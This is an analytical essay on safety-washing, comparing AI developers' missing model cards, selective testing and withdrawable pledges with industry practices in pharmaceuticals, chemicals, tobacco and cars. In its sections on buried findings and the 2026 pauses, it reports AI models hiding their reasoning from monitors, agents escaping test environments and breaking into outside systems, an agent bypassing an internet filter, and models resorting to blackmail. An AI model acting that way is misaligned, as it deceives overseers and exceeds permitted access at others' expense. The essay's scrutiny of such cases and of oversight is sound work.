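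Companies published all but one of the 38 positive trials of older antidepressants. Most of the other 36 trials never appeared, and most of those that did read as if the drug had worked. The drugs still beat placebo in the full data, so the published trials overstated a real benefit. They also distorted comparisons between drugs, because they overstated some drugs' benefits more than others'. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* reports that replacing the published data with the FDA's shrinks the effect by 10 percent for fluoxetine (Prozac) but by 41 percent for nefazodone.

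Two reforms took effect after most of the older trials and before most of the newer ones. Since 2005, leading medical journals have refused to publish a trial unless its sponsor registered it before enrolling patients. The public entry lists what the trial will measure, so readers can notice if the trial is never published or if its authors later emphasize a different outcome. A 2007 law also required companies to report the results of many trials.

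Turner and colleagues found that honest reporting of negative trials rose from 11 percent among older trials to 47 percent among newer ones. Registration seems to have helped. Of the 15 newer negative trials they listed, all eight with a registry number appeared in journals, though two were reported misleadingly. Only one of the seven without a number was published. Five of the six unpublished trials tested vilazodone, whose two positive trials both appeared in journals.

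These numbers are small, and registration may not explain all of the improvement. The newer trials were typically three times as large as the older ones, and larger trials are harder to ignore. But the improvement fits Lyon and Maxwell's model, in which a company gains less from silence once outsiders know that it has the facts.

### Who pays for research on AI

Abdalla and Abdalla wrote the best-known early comparison between tobacco funding and technology companies' funding of AI research. They found 49 computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley who had published on the ethics or social effects of AI. Of the 33 whose financial history they could determine, 19 had received a grant or award from a large technology company. In all, 32 of the 33 had some financial tie to one, though the tie could be a student fellowship or an internship from years earlier.

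Others quote the last result as "97 percent", but that covers only the 33 professors whose history is known. The share of all 49 with a tie could be anywhere from 65 to 98 percent. Even 65 percent is a lot, but a tie doesn't show that the money affected anyone's conclusions. Abdalla and Abdalla say they can't prove intent to influence academics, because no lawsuit has yet produced internal documents like the tobacco companies'. They argue that funding can influence researchers without such intent, since people who need grants will propose projects that funders like.

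Abdalla and Abdalla's most direct evidence that companies steer research concerns Google's own employees. According to leaked documents, Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" and to consult the policy and public relations teams before publishing on certain topics. Abdalla and Abdalla suspect that companies may screen university grants in a similar way, but don't show that this happens. They also acknowledge that the comparison with tobacco is imperfect, because technology has large benefits, its harms are harder to trace to a cause than a smoker's death, and researchers often can't study a company's systems without its cooperation.

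*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025), a later and larger study, covers about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022. Papers funded by large technology companies received more citations and were more likely to cite one another. The money may have brought these papers attention, or the companies may have picked researchers who were already doing influential work.

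The closest parallel to the tobacco Council comes from research on social media. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) finds that half of the studies in top journals had industry ties that their authors should have been able to disclose, and that most didn't disclose them. Authors with ties tended to study topics other than the effects of platform-wide features, which would be the obvious target for a regulator. This could happen without any pressure from the companies if researchers who need company data choose questions they can answer with it, but the public would still learn less about those features.

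*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) warns about joint projects in which company scientists get a "first look" at the results. They could quietly drop a project if they dislike the results, and nobody would notice. The paper also says it is clear that most findings about harm remain trade secrets. That may be right, but people outside the companies can't verify it because they can't count the unpublished findings.

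### Missing and late system cards

Developers pay for and run most tests of their AI models, and they summarize the results in a system card, sometimes called a model card. Some developers have released models without one. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and advertised its benchmark scores, but published no card. Fortune (2025) reported that critics said this broke promises Google made at the White House in 2023 and at an international summit in 2024. Google called the release experimental and published a card about three weeks later.

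In July 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to be open about its risk assessments. Dan Hendrycks, a co-author of the 2023 survey that defined safetywashing, advises xAI on safety. Today Headline's *Elon Musk's xAI's newest model, Grok 4* reports that he said the company had tested for dangerous capabilities, but he didn't give the results. A researcher at Anthropic, one of xAI's competitors, called the missing card "reckless". xAI published a card in August.

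A developer can also avoid a new report by treating a new model as an old one. In February 2026 Google released an upgraded version of Gemini 3 Deep Think that scored 84.6 percent on a difficult reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google promises in its safety framework to run new evaluations after a "material increase in performance". According to Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, a Google spokesperson first said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later said that further tests by Google had confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the release, Google published a model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Model Republic suspects that the upgraded Deep Think had run on that model from the start.

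Chinese AI developers rarely publish safety results for their models. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers had released since 2021. According to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*, 31 of them had a published safety result, and only nine had one by launch. The developers may have tested other models privately. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American companies, so the count doesn't show how much less often Chinese developers publish results.

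*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reviewed 100 model cards and found that more than 90 percent covered technical subjects, but often fewer than half covered subjects critical to safety. A developer may also use the card to interpret its own rules. In February 2026 a watchdog, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that the watchdog had misread the framework. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" but said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report published with the model.

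California now requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments by the time they release a new model. They can do this in a system card, according to the text of the law on Counsel Stack. The requirement covers only assessments that a developer carries out under its own framework, so a developer that never planned a test has no result to report.

### Have AI companies buried their findings?

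In September and October 2026, journalists reported that employees at leading AI companies had raised safety concerns. MK's *Сотрудники OpenAI предупреждали о рисках ИИ, но их проигнорировали* (2026), a Russian summary of a *New York Times* report, says that two OpenAI employees warned managers months before a release that testing lacked proper controls. Managers reportedly demanded faster tests to meet the schedule and never added further protections. OpenAI said it now takes all reports of vulnerabilities seriously.

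Axios spoke to more than two dozen people about unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic. The sources described models that hid how they reached their answers or invented explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could delay releases. Anthropic said it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us".

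If these accounts are accurate, employees knew things about the models that customers didn't. But the accounts describe ignored warnings and rushed tests, not a finished study that a company suppressed, the way Reynolds suppressed its data on smoke. Such studies may exist, but the evidence for them is much weaker than the evidence against the tobacco companies, which comes from the companies' own memos.

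There is also good evidence that AI companies disclose unfavorable results. In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, and its head of safety systems said publicly that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what users had authorized it to do. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* also mentions that OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed that their models broke into other organizations' systems during testing. Anthropic has published experiments in which leading models, including its own, resorted to blackmail. A cigarette company in 1954 seems unlikely to have announced that it had cancelled a brand because of its own test results.

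These disclosures aren't always prompt. OpenAI's models got into Australian government systems without permission in June 2026, and the public found out in September, according to KBC's *OpenAI scraps rollout of new model over safety concerns*. A company may have good reasons to wait while it investigates a break-in, but customers were using OpenAI's other products in the meantime.

### The choice of what to test

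A developer that publishes every bad result it finds still decides what to test. It can choose to test whether its model helps amateurs make a weapon without testing whether it helps trained chemists. It can also give up on a difficult test after a day, even though a determined criminal would spend a month on the same task.

A developer that runs a safety test several times can also choose which score to report. Suppose a medicine chatbot's score varies by chance, with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the developer runs the test five times and reports only the best score, that score will on average be about 2.3 points too high, and a reader who sees only that score can't tell that there were four other runs.

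*Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes that developers say whether they evaluated earlier versions of a model without reporting the results, and how they deal with the risk of selective reporting. It also suggests a way to register secret tests. Before running a test, the developer publishes a hash of the plan, a short code that a computer calculates from the text. The code reveals nothing about the plan, but if the developer later publishes a version with even one word changed, its code won't match the original. Outsiders could also count the codes and ask about any plan that the developer never revealed.

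Registering test plans only works if developers register all of them, and they have no reason to register a test that might embarrass them unless someone requires it. Turner could measure the effect of the missing antidepressant trials because the FDA had a full list of trials. No regulator has such a list for AI developers' tests, so nobody can say how much published AI results exaggerate safety.

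### "There isn't enough evidence"

A company that controls much of the evidence can also argue that there is too little evidence to justify regulation. In *Smokescreen*, an essay for AI Frontiers, Hiscott (2025) argues that this is happening with AI. Opponents of regulation say that policy should follow evidence, and that the evidence of danger is still weak. Hiscott agrees with the principle but thinks the evidence is weak partly because of who collects it. AI companies do a large fraction of safety research, and have become more secretive about their results since 2020. Researchers mostly test models on benchmarks, which leave out much of what happens in ordinary use. Companies have an incentive not to produce evidence of danger if lawmakers won't regulate without it.

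A lack of bad news is stronger evidence of safety when the tester would have published any bad results. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that a model has some dangerous ability, and that a test would detect the ability 80 percent of the time. If independent scientists run the test, always publish, and report no sign of the ability, the chance that the model has it falls to about 8 percent. If the developer runs the test and publishes only one bad result in four, the absence of a bad report lowers the chance only to about 26 percent. A lawmaker who treats the two cases alike will be far too confident that the developer's model is safe.

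Hiscott quotes S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who later wrote that a demand for scientific proof is "usually the first reaction of the guilty". But innocent people ask for proof too, and a shortage of evidence can't justify every proposed rule. The tobacco comparison is also weaker here than it looks. By 1954 independent scientists had published strong evidence against cigarettes, and the industry aimed to make people doubt it. There is much less evidence for some of the dangers people fear from AI, such as help with biological weapons, and honest experts disagree about them.

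This objection mostly doesn't apply to Hiscott's proposals, because they are designed to produce evidence. She wants research institutes that don't depend on the industry, and rules requiring developers to register their models, document risky behavior and monitor what happens after release. She calls such rules process regulations, as opposed to substantive regulations, which limit what a company may produce. Requiring nutrition labels on food is a process regulation, while banning an ingredient is a substantive one. Process regulations also cost money to follow, which would burden small developers most. But someone who sincerely thinks there is too little evidence to restrict AI should find it hard to oppose collecting more, as long as the companies aren't the only ones collecting it.

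## Voluntary codes and promises that can be withdrawn

A company can also mislead people about the future by promising to be careful later. It gains trust immediately, but the promise becomes a burden only when it requires something the company would rather not do. By then, the company may be able to change the wording.

Suppose a company that sells a medicine chatbot promises to take it offline if it ever gives dangerous answers to more than one question in 1,000. The promise brings in 30 million dollars of hospital contracts. If the chatbot fails, going offline would cost the company 200 million, while breaking the promise would cost it 40 million in lost customers, so the company will break the promise. A careless company with a 70 percent chance of failing expects to lose 28 million this way, which is less than the 30 million it gains. It therefore makes the same promise as a careful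 company, and hospitals can't use the promise to tell the two apart.

If breaking the promise would cost 300 million, either company would keep it and go offline if its chatbot failed. The careless company would therefore expect to lose 140 million by promising, so it doesn't promise. A careful company with a 5 percent chance of failing expects to lose 10 million and still promises, which makes the same promise a costly signal.

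### What makes a promise checkable

Customers can't punish a broken promise unless they can tell that the company broke it. Five things make this possible.

1. A measurable duty. "We put patients first" rules nothing out, but a limit of one dangerous answer in 1,000 does.
2. A date, or an event that starts the clock. Without one, the company can always say that it's still working on it.
3. A named judge who doesn't work for the company.
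4. A consequence, such as taking the chatbot offline or refunding the hospitals.
5. A bar on quiet revision. The company announces changes before they take effect and keeps the old text where people can find it.

The fifth point allows a company to drop some promises. The FTC left its tar test in place for 42 years, and smokers would have been better off if it had dropped the test sooner. But a company that drops a promise openly gives its customers a chance to respond.

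### Responsible Care

The chemical industry has the best-measured voluntary code. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 percent. Most people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another, so careful companies suffered for their rivals' accidents. In a chapter published by the National Academies, Nash observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public or the government distrusts.

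In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted the Responsible Care code and made it a condition of membership. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, a 2000 study by King and Lenox, describes how it worked. The code contained more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. It required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying how much, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company graded its own progress once a year. One of the association's board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the code, but it had never expelled one.

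To find out whether the code worked, King and Lenox used a government database of toxic emissions from 3,606 chemical facilities, owned by about 1,500 companies, between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of rubbing alcohol. Then they compared each facility's emissions with the emissions they would expect from a facility of its size and type.

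Companies that polluted more than similar companies were more likely to be members. After the code began, non-members' annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by about 2. In a second analysis, which measured each company against the rest of its sector, members again improved more slowly than non-members. That gap was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between companies, so they were cautious about claiming that the code did harm. They were more confident that it hadn't made members improve faster than non-members.

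Comparing members with non-members is unreliable because companies chose whether to join. The code would look less effective than it was if companies joined because they were struggling to reduce pollution, and more effective if they joined because they already planned to reduce it. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* addresses this by looking for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant being studied. For example, political pressure over a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey might push Dow to join, which would also make its Louisiana plant a member. If the Louisiana plant then became cleaner, the code would be a likely cause.

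This method assumes that Dow doesn't use what it learns in New Jersey to clean up in Louisiana. If it does, the method probably makes the code look more effective than it was. Even so, in data on 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found that membership did not reduce pollution per employee on average. In several of their analyses, it increased toxic air pollution per employee by 7 to 9 percent. Their final estimate, published in 2013 and based on 3,278 plants, was that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent. Pollution in that sample was falling by about 4 percent a year, so the increase offset between three and four years of decline. The size of the effect clearly depends on the sample and the method.

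The raw figures were much more flattering. During the 1990s, members' toxic air pollution per employee fell by 11.8 percent a year, compared with 2.6 percent for non-members. The association could truthfully have advertised those numbers. But members tended to be dirtier to begin with, and dirty plants often have cheap improvements left to make.

Responsible Care did better on accidents than on emissions. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) studied 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented about 3 accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69 percent. When they matched members with similar non-members, the estimate fell to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but both methods suggest that membership reduced accidents. One possible explanation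 is that explosions are expensive for the company, so managers welcomed advice on preventing them, while lower emissions mostly benefit the neighbors.

### What outside certification changed

In 2002 the association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, announced that outside auditors would have to certify every member. That October, when a reporter asked about King and Lenox's findings, an industry representative replied that a "modernized management system" had replaced the old codes, according to the Duke Chronicle (2002). The audits started in 2005, and members had until the end of 2007 to complete the first round.

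Certification gave the code an outside assessor and a deadline, two things it had lacked, but it doesn't seem to have changed the results. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members' plants with other chemical plants before and after the change, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made the same comparison for accidents at 1,136 facilities and found no significant effect.

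The auditors certified that a company had a system for setting environmental goals and checking its progress, not that it emitted less, so a company with modest goals and good paperwork could pass. The code also came to add less to what the law already required. An earlier draft by Vidovic and colleagues cites an estimate that laws and regulations covered 75 percent of the original Responsible Care activities by 2002, up from 13 percent in 1988.

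A regulator helped enforce the nuclear industry's code. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, American nuclear operators set up their own institute to inspect plants. King and Lenox report that the institute twice passed its findings to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which in one case ordered a plant to shut down. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King concludes that effective codes rely on impartial checks and on pressure from regulators or campaign groups.

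### AI companies' promises

AI developers have made many promises about safety since 2023. The table applies the five points to four of the best known.

| Promise | Measurable duty | Date | Outside judge | Consequence | Bar on quiet revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's computing pledge (2023) | A percentage, with no agreed way to calculate it | Within four years | No | No | No |
| White House commitments (2023) | Mostly vague | No | No | No | No |
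| Seoul commitments (2024) | Publish a safety framework | February 2025 | No | No | No |
| Anthropic's pause pledge (2023) | Pause if safeguards fall behind a model's abilities | When a model reaches a threshold | No | No | Yes |

None of these promises included a penalty for breaking it, but a company that uses a false promise to attract customers may face penalties under consumer protection law.

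### OpenAI's computing pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems more intelligent than people. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute means time on the specialized chips used to train and run AI models. Researchers inside and outside OpenAI could take the promise as evidence that the company was serious, since chips were scarce and every product team wanted them.

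Kahn (2024) reports in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team never got close to that share. Six unnamed people familiar with the team's work told him this, and said that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more chips. OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's request for comment. Tech Brew relays a later *New Yorker* report that the team received around 1 to 2 percent, on the oldest hardware.

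One of Kahn's sources said that nobody ever told the team how to calculate the promised 20 percent. If OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023, the team might have expected 20 units every year, or 5 units a year for four years. It might also have received 1 or 2 units a year at first and the rest at the end, which would have let OpenAI provide very little for three years and still claim to be on schedule. The pledge also covered only the computing power OpenAI had already secured, so if the company's total grew tenfold, the promised amount would be only 2 percent of it.

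The question became moot in May 2024, less than a year into the four-year period, when both of the team's leaders resigned and OpenAI disbanded the team. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike and said that safety work had to keep improving. They wanted to emphasize testing the models the company was building over theories about controlling future ones. That approach is defensible, but it doesn't explain why the team was short of chips while the promise was still in effect.

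### The White House and Seoul commitments

OpenAI was also one of seven companies that made eight promises to the White House in July 2023. Nine others joined later. The promises included testing models for dangers, protecting them from theft and researching their risks to society. The first version applied only to models more powerful than any then available, so it did not cover the products the companies were selling when they signed it.

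Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions. They searched for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that each of the 16 companies had kept them. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80. Apple, which signed a year after the first group, scored 13.

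The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and use. Eleven of the 16 scored zero and the average was 17 percent. (Wang and colleagues also give an average of 22.9 percent, but with eleven zeros and no score above two-thirds, it can't be higher than 21.)

A score of zero means the researchers found no public evidence, so a company that kept its excellent security secret would also score zero. Most of the promises didn't require companies to publish anything. Some high scores mean little too. The average for labeling AI-generated images and sound was 92 percent, partly because companies that make no such models passed automatically. Every company reported what its model could do, which it would have wanted to advertise anyway. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had tested for every kind of danger on the White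 House's list.

The promises were worded so vaguely that they were hard to score. The companies had promised to work on "protecting children", for example, without specifying how. Meta got credit for its partnership with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some child abuse material. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed only 76 percent of the time before they discussed their differences. If trained scorers with a written rubric disagree this often, customers have little hope of telling whether a company kept its word.

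The study also can't show whether the promises changed what companies did. OpenAI might have done the same safety work without making any promises to the White House. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a promise, saying what they did to keep it and what they would have done anyway.

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before another summit in France the following February. The promise specified an action and a deadline, so outsiders could easily see who had broken it. Several companies published nothing by the deadline. xAI published a draft in February 2025 and said a final version would follow within three months, but released it only in August. OpenAI and Anthropic already had frameworks when they signed, so this part of the promise required almost no new work from them.

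The Seoul companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below an "intolerable" level. This promise would cost far more to keep, but each company decides for itself what is intolerable and whether its model has reached that point.

### Promises that depend on competitors

A promise to hold back a model becomes harder to keep when a rival is about to release one. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework saying it may relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

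OpenAI's reasoning makes sense for a single decision. If criminals can already use a rival's model to plan a cyberattack, they gain little from OpenAI's version, and withholding it mostly hurts honest customers. But if every developer has such a clause, safeguards can weaken across the industry. Suppose a reckless company releases a model with no safeguards, and a second company relaxes its rules but stays slightly stricter. A third can then cite both competitors to justify relaxing its own rules. Each company can keep its promise to be safer than the one before it and still end up with much weaker safeguards than it started with.

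Anthropic went further in February 2026 with version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The original policy committed the company to pausing if its safeguards couldn't keep up with its models' abilities. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company will no longer pause if it lacks a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the world could become less safe, because the least careful companies would set the pace of development. In place of the old pledge, it promised to publish reports on its models' risks and a roadmap of its safety work.

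This argument may well be right, but it could have been made just as well in 2023, when Anthropic first made the pledge and already had competitors. People who joined or praised the company because of the pledge presumably thought it would apply even when pausing would hurt the company, since a promise to pause is only needed when there is a reason not to. The new promises are easier to check, because anyone can see whether a report has appeared, but they also require much less of the company.

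A company can withdraw a safety pledge without safety-washing. If Anthropic meant its pledge in 2023 and dropped it openly in 2026, people knew its actual position both times. The policy required the company to publish changes before they took effect, so journalists could report this one immediately. The pledge would become safety-washing if Anthropic kept taking credit for it after dropping it, for instance by telling recruits that it is the company that promised to stop.

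### The 2026 accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

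The accord adds an auditor, who could become the outside judge that the 2023 commitments lacked. Earlier in September, Anthropic had promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI had said it would do the same. If the auditors only confirm that each company has a safety committee and a written procedure, they may change as little as the chemical industry's auditors did under Responsible Care. They would be more useful if they checked results, such as how often an AI model got out of its test environment last quarter and how long the company took to notice.

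Trump also said he would name someone to oversee the accord. On October 4 he chose Jay Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo. There had not been time for any audits by early October. A company that ignores the auditor's findings would face embarrassment but no fine.

### The pauses of 2026

During the same months, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their work, and OpenAI shelved a model it had planned to release. These were greater sacrifices than signing an accord. If the companies' safety frameworks caused these decisions, the frameworks are worth more than critics say.

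OpenAI's pauses began after its AI agents, which were supposed to be isolated in a test, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, between July 11 and 13. On July 20 OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible. On August 7 it said it couldn't rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the highest level for cyberattacks in its framework, "Critical". It paused any internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter controls. On August 18 it announced that it had also paused some of its training for two weeks, and its largest planned training run stayed on hold until August 28, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

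The August 7 pause is the best evidence that the framework works. The framework requires safeguards for a "Critical" model while the company is still developing it, and this threshold, written in advance, seems to have served its purpose. But OpenAI announced the pause 18 days after linking its agents to the break-in, so its executives had another strong reason to be careful. The framework was also already in force when the agents escaped.

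OpenAI's next pause more clearly followed an incident. On September 20 an agent in training got past a filter that was supposed to keep it off the internet and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run. By September 25 it had said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools. The Press Trust of India links this pause to the September incident, and the Associated Press to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

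Anthropic's pause also followed incidents. On July 30 it disclosed that its models had broken into three organizations during badly configured tests. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it said it had stopped external tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments (simulated tasks in which a model learns by trial and error) for several weeks. Six months earlier, Anthropic had removed its pledge to pause, so it evidently didn't need the pledge to take these steps. But the old pledge was about holding back more capable models until the safeguards were ready, which could take far longer than a few weeks.

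These pauses are weaker evidence of concern for safety than their cost suggests. Even a careless developer might stop for two weeks after its agents had attacked another company, because a second attack could bring lawsuits and new laws. OpenAI also faced a Senate investigation from early September, and the FTC was already looking into the industry.

The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October, is harder to explain this way. As far as the public knows, this model hadn't attacked anyone, so OpenAI could have released it. Instead, OpenAI acted on its own finding that the model didn't reliably stay within its authorization, which is what a safety framework is supposed to make a company do. Yet the capability thresholds in OpenAI's 2025 framework concern biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself, and a model can fail to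 follow instructions without crossing any of them. Agents had already exceeded their authorization that summer, so OpenAI's managers may have seen the danger of releasing another one even if they had no framework.

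## Redefining safety and shifting responsibility to users

A company can keep all its safety promises and still leave its customers in danger if the promises are about a different danger from the one that hurts them. For decades, American carmakers paid to teach people to drive carefully, which was worthwhile, while selling cars that injured people unnecessarily in crashes.

### Blaming the driver

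From the 1920s to the 1960s, American traffic safety focused mostly on controlling how people behaved on the road. The Collaborative Sciences Center for Road Safety's *History of Traffic Safety Paradigms in the United States* calls this the "control" period. The car industry supported this approach and in 1937 set up the Automotive Safety Foundation, which funded driver education, police training and better traffic planning. Dealers also lent cars to high schools for driving lessons.

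According to Berkeley Media Studies Group (2004), carmakers vigorously promoted the view that drivers cause accidents. They also said that nobody could do much to prevent injuries once an accident had begun.

Changing drivers isn't necessarily the best way to save lives, even though drivers cause most crashes. Suppose 1,000 serious crashes kill 100 people. Driving lessons that prevent a tenth of the crashes would save 10 people, while seat belts that prevent half the deaths would save 50 without preventing any crashes.

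### The second collision

When a car hits a tree, the people inside keep moving until something stops them. Safety engineers call their impact with the inside of the car the second collision, and it causes most of the injuries. How bad it is depends on the distance over which a person stops. The average deceleration is

a = v² / 2d,

where v is the speed and d is the stopping distance. If a car is going 30 miles an hour and its front crumples by 2 feet, a person whose belt holds them to the seat slows down with the car, at about 15 times the acceleration of gravity. This hurts, but most people survive it. A person without a belt may instead hit a dashboard that gives way by only an inch. The distance is 24 times shorter, so the deceleration is 24 times greater, about 360 times gravity.

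Carmakers could change this distance and remove the parts that did the worst damage. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader describes steering columns that impaled drivers and doors that popped open and let people fall onto the road (Nader, 2021). Researchers had known about remedies for years. Ford sold some of them in 1956, and around the same time the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory built a demonstration car with more than 60 new safety ideas. Nader wrote that its occupants could survive a head-on crash at 50 miles an hour with minor scratches, and that it had cost a tiny fraction of Buick's yearly advertising budget.

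The driving lessons were what they claimed to be, so they weren't safety-washing. But some carmakers said that little could prevent injuries in a crash, though their own engineers could have told them otherwise. Drivers and legislators who believed the claim had less reason to demand safer cars, which spared the industry the cost of redesigning them.

### Nader and General Motors

Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed*, published in November 1965, accused carmakers of neglecting safety in favor of style and power. One chapter explained the second collision to the public. The book's most famous target was General Motors' (GM) Chevrolet Corvair. Nader said the car's rear suspension could make drivers lose control.

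GM hired private detectives, who questioned Nader's friends and acquaintances about his private life. The company said it wanted to know whether he had a connection to people suing it over the Corvair. In March 1966 GM's president, James Roche, apologized to Nader at a Senate hearing. The scandal helped make his book a bestseller, and GM later paid Nader $425,000 to settle his lawsuit for invasion of privacy.

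Nader may have been wrong about the Corvair. A federal study in 1972 found that the early models handled no worse than comparable cars, though he disputed the finding. His argument about the second collision doesn't depend on the Corvair, because it applied to nearly every car on the road.

On September 9, 1966, President Johnson signed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, which let the federal government set compulsory safety standards for new cars. The first standards took effect in 1968 and covered features such as seat belts and steering columns that collapse in a crash. *Redefining Risks and Redistributing Responsibilities* (2004) describes the 1960s debate as one between "crash avoidance" and "crash-worthiness". Advocates of crash-worthiness wanted cars that would compensate for irresponsible driving, instead of relying on drivers to become responsible.

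### Did the law save lives?

The usual measure is deaths per 100 million vehicle miles. According to CDC's *Motor-Vehicle Safety*, the rate fell from 18 in 1925 to 1.7 in 1997. The table divides this period into four parts.

| Period | Deaths per 100 million miles, start | End | Average change per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1925–1947 | 18 | 8.8 | –3.2% |
| 1947–1961 | 8.8 | 5.2 | –3.7% |
| 1961–1966 | 5.2 | 5.5 | +1.1% |
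| 1966–1997 | 5.5 | 1.7 | –3.7% |

The law seems to have helped when the last row is compared with the third, in which the roads were becoming more dangerous, but it seems to have changed nothing when the last row is compared with the second. Neither comparison shows what would have happened after 1966 without the law.

A column on Common Dreams (2010) credits federal safety policy with the fall in road deaths per 100 million miles from 5.49 in 1966 to 1.13 in 2009, though it misprints these rates as percentages. Americans suffered 33,808 road deaths in 2009, about 130,000 fewer than the roughly 164,000 expected at the 1966 rate. But the rate was already falling before 1966. If it had kept falling at its average pace from 1925 to 1966, there would have been about 47,000 deaths in 2009, which leaves a reduction of only about 13,000 for federal policy and everything else that changed. The policy's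 effect could be larger than that, because the earlier decline might have stopped once the easy improvements ran out.

Other changes included federal funding for state safety programs, which also began in 1966, and the guardrails, better lighting and breakaway signposts that the CDC mentions. The baby boomers were also learning to drive, which would have tended to increase crashes because young drivers crash more.

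Another measure, the yearly death rate, is more favorable to the law. PBS's *Traffic Deaths* shows that this rate fluctuated until about 1970 and then began to fall markedly. Before that, driving became safer per mile, but people drove so much more each year that deaths did not fall. Reese's *Motor Vehicle Accident Deaths in the United States, 1950-67* reports that deaths rose from 34,763 in 1950 to 53,041 in 1966.

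The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that the standards had saved no lives overall, because people in safer cars drove less carefully and killed more pedestrians. Few researchers now think that less careful driving cancels out the whole benefit. The most direct evidence for better design comes from comparing how people fare in similar crashes with and without a particular feature, as the Cornell researchers did with Ford's steering wheel and belts. That evidence supports the idea behind the law, although the national death rate doesn't show exactly how many lives the law saved.

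### How "safety" widened in AI

Carmakers benefited from a narrow definition of safety that left out the design of the car. In AI, the term has come to cover more, which creates a different opportunity to mislead.

*Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) traces the change in what "safety" means. "Concept creep" is the psychologist Nick Haslam's term for the way words about harm gradually come to cover more. For example, "bullying" once meant repeated, deliberate aggression by a stronger child. In Haslam's terms, it has expanded horizontally to different kinds of behavior, such as adults shunning a colleague, and vertically to milder acts that happen only once.

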